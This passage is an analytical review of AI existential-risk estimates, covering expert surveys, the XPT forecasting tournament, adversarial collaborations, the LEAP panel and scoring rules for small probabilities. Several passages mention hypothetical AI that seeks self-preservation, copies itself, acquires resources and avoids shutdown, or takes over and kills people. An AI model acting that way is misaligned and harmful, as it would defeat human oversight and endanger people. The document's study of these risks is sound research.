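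Surveys that select for people who expect powerful AI could plausibly overstate the risk, but such people need not be pessimistic. Participants in the 2023 survey gave a median probability of 10% to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one, and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Selection of this kind could raise the estimates for both extremes and lower those for the neutral outcomes in between.

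People who fear AI may also refuse to build it, which would bias estimates from within the field downward. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, for instance, a survey of the company's staff would have missed one of its most worried former employees. The same study of students could test for this if it continued long enough to interview people who later left. Resignations over safety show that some people do leave for this reason, but without a count of those who leave or stay away, the effect on the average estimate is unknown.

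Employees of AI companies have a financial reason to believe that their products are safe. If this affects their estimates, people in industry should be less worried than academics. Grace and colleagues found the same median in both groups. Field asked AI experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that catastrophic AI risks are generally overstated. Industry professionals agreed more than academics, as predicted, with averages of 3.57 and 3.27, but the survey included only about 18 people from industry.

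"Industry" is also a crude category. It includes engineers whose income would hardly change if the leading AI companies failed, and it leaves out professors who consult for those companies. A better test would compare employees who own shares in an AI company with colleagues who do similar work and own none, but nobody appears to have published one. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict, which would be sensible even if financial interests turned out to have only a small effect on forecasts.

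Concern for reputation could bias answers in either direction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a high p(doom) can signal membership of a community, so people may state a higher number than they believe. But in the 2023 survey, about 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers whose colleagues hold this view have a reason to state a low number, or none, because a high one would be embarrassing.

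Researchers could test both claims by asking the same people for their estimates anonymously and then under their own names. Higher public estimates would suggest that people were signaling, and lower ones that they were embarrassed. The 2023 survey and Field's were both anonymous, which removed much of the pressure, but neither offers this comparison. The anonymous median of 5% shows that researchers will give estimates of several percent without an audience. But people who have often repeated a number in public may have come to believe it, and anonymity would not undo that.

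### Whether knowledge leads to concern

If worried people know more about AI risk than others do, their estimates might deserve extra weight. Field asked experts how well they knew four concepts from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Experts who were less familiar with it tended to agree more that catastrophic risks are overstated.

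The pattern was similar for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew the concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. On this reading, people who study the arguments come to recognise the risk, and a survey dominated by people who have never studied them will produce estimates that are too low. But concern could equally lead people to study the arguments. Someone who already fears AI has more reason to read about instrumental convergence than someone who thinks the fear is silly. The higher estimates of people who have read the arguments would then not be evidence that the risk is high.

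The correlation is also weak. For instrumental convergence it was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship program in Cambridge. They disagreed strongly that the risks were overstated, averaging 1.57 on the five-point scale. A small group who knew the terms and took the danger seriously could produce much of a correlation this weak. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and Field warns that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

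The most worried experts in Field's survey were slightly less familiar than the others with ordinary machine learning concepts, as distinct from AI safety concepts. A sceptic could argue from this that technical knowledge reassures people, but the causation may run the other way, because people who worry about future superintelligence may spend less time on present-day methods.

The 2023 survey had a similar result. Participants who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about it a lot because they are concerned. Their preprint also reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, but another table gives the same group a median of 5% for that outcome. Both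 figures cannot be correct, so the 71% figure is unreliable.

Researchers can separate the two readings by choosing at random which people to inform. Field tried this on a small scale, randomly assigning participants one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had any effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. People also learn much less from a few minutes of reading than from months of study, so the experiment is very weak evidence against the view that deeper knowledge would change people's minds.

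### An audience at Harvard

People heard more argument at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the estimates of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event.

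The median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. People had to choose among seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
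|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' estimates rose more, as one would expect if learning the arguments makes people worry. But newcomers are also easier to persuade of almost anything, and this audience had just heard a talk by a committed advocate. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt social pressure to report a higher figure, even anonymously. The event changed people's estimates, but without a comparison group that heard, say, an equally skilled sceptic, the survey can't establish whether those estimates became more accurate. The small decline among self-described experts came from only two people.

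Before the event, attendees who knew the arguments well did not give significantly higher estimates than those who didn't. This doesn't fit the idea that knowledge reliably raises concern. However, all of them had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so the newcomers among them were probably more worried than newcomers in general. This could hide a link between knowledge and concern that exists in the wider population.

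The Harvard audience's median before the talk was 50% and AI researchers' was 5%, but this also doesn't show that the audience was ten times as worried. Kestin and Soares adapted the first wording from the 2023 survey but asked people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", while AI researchers were free to assume that governments would step in. The person in the earlier example, who put the risk at 50% without stronger safeguards and 14% overall, could choose the 40–60% range at Harvard and answer 14% in Grace's survey without changing their mind. Each answer would be close to that survey's mean.

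Self-selection is easier to see in another question from the Harvard survey, which had no such condition and used the same wording as earlier polls. Before Soares's talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. Opinion may have shifted by 2026, but the audience was probably already much more concerned than the surrounding population.

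### A panel that rates its own specialties

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study rather than survey a broad sample. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds on 24 kinds of AI risk. If organizations and governments continued their existing practices, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24. The average estimate for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%.

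"Catastrophe" in this study can mean a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. According to Carlsmith, Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion. A person could, without contradiction, think a catastrophe of this kind has a 20% chance of happening and extinction a tiny chance, so the panel's figures provide very little evidence about whether estimates of extinction are inflated.

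The choice of raters is a separate problem, because experts judged the probability of harm only for risks in which they had expertise. People who nominate themselves as experts on a danger have usually spent years on it, which few would do if they thought the danger imaginary. They may know things that others don't, but the procedure leaves out anyone who looked into the risk, found it unconvincing and moved on. Saeri and colleagues accept that biases may have inflated the judgments. They could measure this one by asking the whole panel to rate every risk and comparing the specialists' figures with everyone else's. All the experts did choose their top three concerns from the full list, and the results differed somewhat from the severity ratings. For example, overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. That difference is hard to interpret because concern and severity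 are not the same thing.

A Delphi study can also increase agreement among experts without making their answers more accurate. Reading other people's reasons helps someone who misunderstood the question or missed a fact. It helps less when the whole group shares a mistaken assumption, since nobody is likely to point it out.

### Precise averages of uncertain opinions

Large surveys measure opinion quite precisely. The mean of 16.2% in the 2023 survey has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, based on 1,321 answers with a standard deviation of 23 points. If the participants were a random sample of AI authors, the average for the whole field would almost certainly be between 14% and 18%. Surveying ten times as many people would narrow that range, but it would not reduce an error that most respondents share.

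The same survey includes two well-measured forecasts that can't both be right. Participants asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave an even chance by 2047. Others, assigned at random, were asked when machines could do every occupation and gave an even chance only by 2116. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the 69-year gap, and they count such inconsistencies as evidence that AI researchers are not accurate forecasters on every question they answered. The survey can't show which date is closer to the truth, or whether a 5% or a 16% risk of extinction is.

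## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Most survey respondents answer a question about extinction within a minute or two. In a forecasting tournament, participants research each question, write down their reasons, argue with one another and earn money if they are right. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, identified the first superforecasters in such tournaments, where participants usually learned within a year or so whether they had been right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit existential risks badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. They and their colleagues tried to adapt the format in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

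### Four months of argument

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate change and 15 in long-run threats to humanity in general. Everyone estimated the chance that various dangers would cause extinction, or a global catastrophe, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much a developer would spend on training the largest AI model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000.

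Participants first made their forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams, where they could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers merged the teams so that each included both groups. Finally, every team read the other teams' forecasts and could update its own one last time. Participants explained their reasoning at each stage and wrote more than five million words in all.

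The organizers paid for both persuasion and accuracy. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. For the short-run questions, the organizers set money aside to reward accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. A $10 reward payable in 2100 would not motivate anyone to work harder, so for the long-run questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say (reciprocal scoring). However, the published medians mostly come from participants' own beliefs, which the organizers did not directly reward.

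| Outcome | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war by 2100 | 0.07% | 0.5% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes by 2100 | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

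The experts in each row are specialists in that danger. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he had half expected the experts to be more worried about everything, perhaps because they were worse at handling small probabilities. The last row is evidence against this explanation, because experts and superforecasters gave virtually identical answers for natural causes, such as asteroids. But people can estimate natural risks from the geological record, and agreement there doesn't show which group is right about AI. The nuclear specialists also gave their own subject a much higher risk than the superforecasters did. Specialists may know more about the danger, or people who think a danger is serious may be more likely to specialize in it.

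Superforecasters and AI experts seem to have disagreed much more about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity than about whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Dividing each group's median extinction estimate by its median catastrophe estimate suggests that superforecasters expected roughly 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and AI experts roughly 25%. These percentages are approximate because the ratio of two medians need not be any individual's ratio.

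Several teams thought killing everyone would be extremely hard. About two million people live in the Sahara, and some isolated tribes need nothing from the rest of the world, so an AI would have to hunt down people who posed no threat to it. Others replied that AI could design a new pathogen, or that people would give it control of critical systems because it was so much more efficient. Participants also argued about whether recent progress would continue and whether governments would regulate AI in time.

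Estimates varied far more within each group than the medians did between groups, so knowing whether someone was a superforecaster or an AI expert would have been a poor guide to their estimate. Even excluding answers of exactly zero, the superforecasters' highest estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest. At least a tenth of the superforecasters gave estimates below David Thorstad's one in several million, which was by far the lowest among Carlsmith's reviewers. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' estimates ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

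Participants who thought one danger was large tended to think the others were too. This may reflect temperament, since some people are gloomier about everything than others. But Karger pointed out that the dangers themselves might be linked, for example if they all depend on how well governments cope with new threats. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations, and temperament could bias estimates in either direction.

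### Who took part

The organizers recruited experts by contacting universities, companies and research groups and by advertising on blogs and Twitter, so the experts were not a random sample. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI as a major threat. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risks, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

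These differences could have had a large effect on the experts' median. If every expert who had attended a meetup gave a higher estimate than every expert who hadn't, the group's median would be higher than about 86% of the estimates from those who hadn't. That is the extreme case, and the true effect was presumably smaller. The XPT experts' median of 3% isn't unusually high for people in the field. The median was 5% in Grace and colleagues' much larger survey of published AI researchers, though that question also covered disempowerment and set no deadline.

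Selection could also have lowered the experts' estimates. Karger suggested that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent a catastrophe to spend fifty hours forecasting. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. But selection could have raised the superforecasters' estimate. Three superforecasters told Karger that they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks. If many others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general, and 0.38% is too high to represent the whole group's views.

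The background material may also have influenced participants. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5%, and someone with no settled view could easily have ended up near that figure. But one participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, thought the list had held worried people back because they saw 10% as the highest respectable answer. Participants also gave their estimates as percentages, and nobody knows how much the "1 in X" format, which greatly changed the public's answers, would have changed theirs.

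Four months of discussion changed the forecasts little. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger doubted that the discussion caused even these changes, because AI safety was getting more attention in the news at the time. If the experts were reacting to that news, they may have been right to estimate 6% at the start and 3% at the end.

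### Extreme forecasts about the distant future

The best direct evidence that some estimates lean toward pessimism comes from the tournament's journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. They also overestimated how high other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk would be.

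Karger and colleagues connect this to the forecasters' failure to persuade each other. If people weighed evidence impartially, months of sharing it should have brought them closer together. The failure is less puzzling, they argue, if people mostly look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when there is less danger of "embarrassing accuracy feedback". A forecaster who wrongly predicts a breakthrough for next year will soon be proved wrong, but may not live to see a prediction about 2100 tested. On this account, strong proponents kept their short-run forecasts sensible because someone would check them, and let their fears influence their long-run forecasts more because nobody could check those.

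The same pattern would appear if people mainly disagree about the long run. Suppose two forecasters in 2022 agree that AI will be useful and fairly harmless for the next few years, but one expects it to overtake humanity in the 2040s and the other expects this to take centuries. They will make similar short-run forecasts and very different ones for 2100, even if both have considered the evidence fairly. Karger said in the interview that someone near the start of a curve can't easily tell whether it will stay flat or grow exponentially.

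Other answers in the tournament fit this alternative. The two groups differed only modestly on when AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers, with superforecasters expecting it by 2050 and experts by 2038. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave only 2–3%. The experts evidently expected the same kind of technical progress to change the world much more, which would give them a reason to expect more danger as well.

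A survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. It defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace human labor or have an equally transformative effect. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Their doubts about AGI therefore explain some of their optimism, but even when they assumed it would arrive, their estimate was a sixth of the experts'.

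Sceptics also get no feedback on their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at one in a trillion by 2100 is no more likely to be embarrassed than someone who puts it at 50%. If people seek confirmation when nobody can check them, very low estimates should be too low, just as very high ones should be too high. The effect on the average would depend on how many people err in each direction and by how much.

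The two groups may also have disagreed about the near future. The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. The gap looks negligible in percentage points because both figures are tiny, but a 200-fold difference matters in a cost-benefit calculation. For extinction by 2100, the gap is larger in percentage points but smaller as a ratio.

Researchers can check whether someone has predicted other people's forecasts correctly, and the strong proponents erred in the pessimistic direction by overestimating them. This is a different kind of error from misjudging the risk itself. A doctor may correctly diagnose a rare disease and still be wrong to expect that most colleagues would agree. Someone could also know exactly what every AI expert thinks and still be wrong about the risk because they share the experts' mistakes.

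Misjudging one's peers matters more if it affected the estimate itself. Someone who leans toward 10% might settle on 15% because they believe most informed people would say 20%. If those people actually say 2%, the estimate rests on a false premise and should be lower. The error might also suggest that someone mostly talks to people who share the same fears, and so hears few good objections. Both possibilities are reasons to be wary of the highest estimates in the tournament. They matter much less for the experts' median of 3%, since the finding concerns the strongest believers rather than the typical expert.

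### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Some readers of the XPT's results suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other. Participants had to divide their attention among 59 questions, and some contributed little. One superforecaster, Peter McCluskey, admitted that he had forgotten some smart people thought recent AI advances were mostly hype, so he was unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped.

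Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, therefore brought together a smaller group in April and May 2023 for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT and explained their reasoning well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organizers expected them to give estimates above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them. Because the organizers chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how far typical experts and superforecasters disagree.

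The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A world in which AI permanently ruled over billions of healthy people would not count.

The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this might be humanity's most important century, and most questioned AI risk specialists in three group sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two tried to summarize each other's views, then looked for questions that might settle their disagreement.

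| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4%–55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. These changes don't clearly show that they had been too pessimistic before hearing the other side, because three of the six said they were responding to events outside the project. They said that the public and politicians had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often animal species had died out after humans appeared, one had come to think it more likely that AI would take over without causing a catastrophe as the project defined it, and one gave no reason. Among the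 sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

The two sides understood each other fairly well, judging by their summaries of each other's arguments. This makes it less likely that superforecasters give low estimates only because nobody has explained the danger to them, or that experts are worried only because they have never heard from an intelligent sceptic.

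Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers might change people's estimates of the risk. Most would have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

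The sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. It would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but narrow the gap between the groups by less than one percentage point. The concerned group would be reassured if several more years of progress passed without such a finding. The two groups could therefore watch the same developments until 2030, revise their estimates sensibly, and still be nearly 20 points apart.

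Participants also named whether their own peers would change their minds as an informative crux. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. People may also want to agree with their friends. In either case, estimates from members of the same community are not independent, so a hundred similar estimates may contain little more evidence than ten.

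The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%, so the sceptics were not assuming that AI progress would stall. The gap between the groups was still large when the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, with a median of 1% among the sceptics and 32% in the concerned group. Their disagreement therefore did not depend only on whether a few people would survive.

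The two groups' estimates were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population, or leave people with very low well-being. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100. The 30% covers more outcomes than their 0.12%, so the two can't be compared directly. But their low figure for this century depends on a long delay between AI that outperforms people at most mental work and AI that controls what happens next. If that delay were a few decades instead of several centuries, their own reasoning would imply that the estimate was too low.

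Sceptics also tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, so they considered rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. This group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the worried side may rely on theoretical arguments only because it predicts a break with the past, which has no past examples. Another reader agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that long arguments about the future usually fail and that this one had not persuaded smart people with good forecasting records. AI safety researchers also have more at stake, because if they are right they are among the most important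 people in history, whereas a superforecaster has little to lose by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

Both readers have a point. An argument's failure to convince good forecasters is some evidence against it, but less so if they would reject almost any argument for an unprecedented event. Another comment on the summary suggested checking whether the worried group trusts long theoretical arguments about many subjects or makes an exception for AI. If they make an exception, they are probably attached to the conclusion; otherwise they are at least consistent, whether or not their trust is justified.

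### Forecasters with a higher estimate

Forecasters with good records don't always give low estimates. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters who have done very well in competitions, put the chance of a "misaligned AI takeover" by 2100 at 25%. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* asked why this differed so much from the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe.

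The Samotsvety and XPT estimates differ partly because they refer to different events. AI could take control without killing a tenth of humanity, which would count for Samotsvety but not for the XPT. If people used AI to make a weapon that killed a billion others, that would count for the XPT but might not be a takeover. Samotsvety also assumed that no other catastrophe would happen before AI arrived with the planning and strategic abilities that Carlsmith describes. This makes their figure higher than an unconditional one would be, though only slightly if they thought an earlier catastrophe unlikely.

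According to the reply to the reader, definitions probably did not explain the whole gap. The reply gave reasons to prefer the XPT, which had 88 superforecasters to Samotsvety's 13 and offered them incentives to be accurate. Also according to the reply, Samotsvety's members had probably thought about the question for longer and known more about the technology. The XPT superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts on the tournament's short-run questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, so comparing their track records would not settle who is right about 2100.

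### Separating the speed of AI from its danger

The XPT participants submitted their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The institute's newer panel, LEAP, asks for forecasts much more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, LEAP asked about a global catastrophe caused by AI. Respondents gave one set of estimates assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians.

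| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

AI is still only an assistant in the slow scenario, but in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Asking about each scenario separately shows whether people disagree about how fast AI will improve or how dangerous it will be once it does.

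Suppose two experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2% with slow progress, 5% with moderate progress and 10% with rapid progress. The first gives these scenarios probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%, for an overall risk of about 5.4%. The second gives them probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%, for an overall risk of 8.2%. If they stated only their overall figures, the second would seem more pessimistic about AI, although the two agree about how dangerous it would be in each scenario.

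The fivefold difference between the 2100 figures doesn't mean that speeding up AI would multiply the risk by five, because rapid progress would also be evidence about the conditions that allowed it. For example, governments might have done little to slow AI down, and some of the extra risk could come from their inaction rather than from speed itself. In their written explanations, though, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress would be more dangerous because it would leave society less time to adapt.

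Comparing these numbers with the XPT's can't show that experts have become less worried. The LEAP experts' 2% with slow progress is close to the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%, and even their 10% with rapid progress is below the XPT experts' 12%. But the XPT participants gave a single figure that already allowed for whatever speeds they thought likely, and the superforecasters among them thought AGI was far off. The two projects also recruited different experts nearly four years apart. Simply averaging LEAP's medians wouldn't give a reliable overall median either, because the people who think rapid progress is likely may also think it is especially dangerous.

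The institute also asked about dangers other than AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the experts' median estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and the typical expert attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Some respondents thought AI would soon play a part in almost every possible disaster, including wars and pandemics. Others thought those dangers were substantial even without AI. Respondents who count an AI-assisted pandemic as an AI catastrophe will give AI a higher figure than those who count it as a biological one, even if they expect the same number of deaths.

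Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. Their median probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises were similarly more worried than he was about the early steps toward catastrophe, but much less worried about the later ones. Some LEAP forecasters expected harm to stop short of a global catastrophe because they thought smaller disasters would lead governments to require protective measures in time.

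## Whether scoring can detect an inflated small probability

Superforecasters earned their title through their scores on hundreds of questions about wars, elections and markets. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such scores can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. If they are right, a forecaster with an excellent record could still give estimates of AI extinction risk that are thousands of times too high, and nobody could tell. Their argument is partly mathematical, and its result depends heavily on how the scores are compared.

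### How scores treat small probabilities

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a bad one, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who thinks rain has an 80% chance can expect a score of 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) by saying 80%, but 0.80 by saying 100%, so the rule encourages exaggeration. Under a proper scoring rule, people get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

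The two best-known proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Dropping its minus sign turns it into a penalty, so lower is better under both rules.

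| Outcome | Brier, forecast of 1% | Brier, forecast of one in a million | Logarithmic, forecast of 1% | Logarithmic, forecast of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event doesn't happen | 0.0001 | almost 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Event happens | 0.98 | almost 1 | 4.6 | 13.8 |

Rare events usually don't happen, and when they don't, forecasts of 1% and one in a million get almost the same score, although one is 10,000 times the other. Under the Brier score, forecasting *q* when the right probability is *p* adds (*q* − *p*)² to the penalty on average. Exaggerating a one-in-a-million risk to 1% adds about 0.0001 per forecast, and understating a 1% risk as one in a million adds the same. Under the logarithmic score, the exaggeration adds about 0.01 and the understatement about 0.08.

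The choice of scoring rule can decide which forecaster looks better. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, found that conclusions about forecasts of world events vary greatly from one proper rule to another. Suppose that 3 out of 1,000 rare events happen. One forecaster gave each event 1%, about three times too high, and another gave each 0.01%, thirty times too low. The first has the better (lower) total under the logarithmic score (23.8 against 27.7), but the second does slightly better under the Brier score (3.00 against 3.04). A tournament that uses the Brier score therefore penalizes forecasters less for dismissing small risks than one that uses the logarithmic score.

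### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, such as a one-in-a-million event. If the two forecast separate sets of events, they would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and a trillion for the Brier score.

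The numbers are so large because chance affects the scores far more than G's error does. G's forecasts are wrong only for the 1% of events with true probabilities below 1%, which barely worsens G's average score. Both forecasters' scores vary a lot depending on whether their 40% and 70% events happen. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average of *N* scores has a typical error of √(0.1/*N*). F's advantage is detectable only when that error is much smaller than the advantage.

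Most of the luck disappears if F and G forecast the same events. Above 1% they always give the same forecast and get the same score, so only the events below G's floor can separate them. Let *e* be the floor, here 0.01. For an event below it with true probability *p*, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is

*p* ln(*p*/*e*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *e*)).

F's average advantage over all events, including the 99% on which F and G agree, is about *e*²/4. The variance of the difference between their scores is also about *e*²/4. F needs roughly 1.645² × variance / advantage² events to come out ahead with 95% probability, because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its center.

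| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per event | *e*²/4 | *e*³/3 |
| Variance of the difference, same events | *e*²/4 | *e*⁴/3 |
| Forecasts needed, separate events | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Forecasts needed, same events | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |

The required number of events falls about a thousandfold for the logarithmic score and more than ten-millionfold for the Brier score. Most of the 108,000 events are still unnecessary, since only about 1,100 of them lie below the floor and an organizer could ask only about events that rare.

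The organizer can also detect inflated probabilities without a perfect forecaster for comparison. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, 1% was probably too high, because the chance of that result would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if the forecasts were right. Equally strong evidence would take 29 events for forecasts of 10% and about 3,000 for forecasts of 0.1%. The same method can detect forecasts that are too low. If someone gives 0.1% to each of 300 such events and three happen, the forecasts were almost certainly too low, because accurate forecasts would give only about a 0.4% chance of three or more.

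As Narayanan and Kapoor say, an overall score can hide the systematic overestimation of tail risks. A forecaster who exaggerates every rare event may still have a better average than a rival by being slightly better on everyday questions. But scoring the rare events separately can reveal the exaggeration if there are a lot of questions about them, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call it "simply empirically undetectable".

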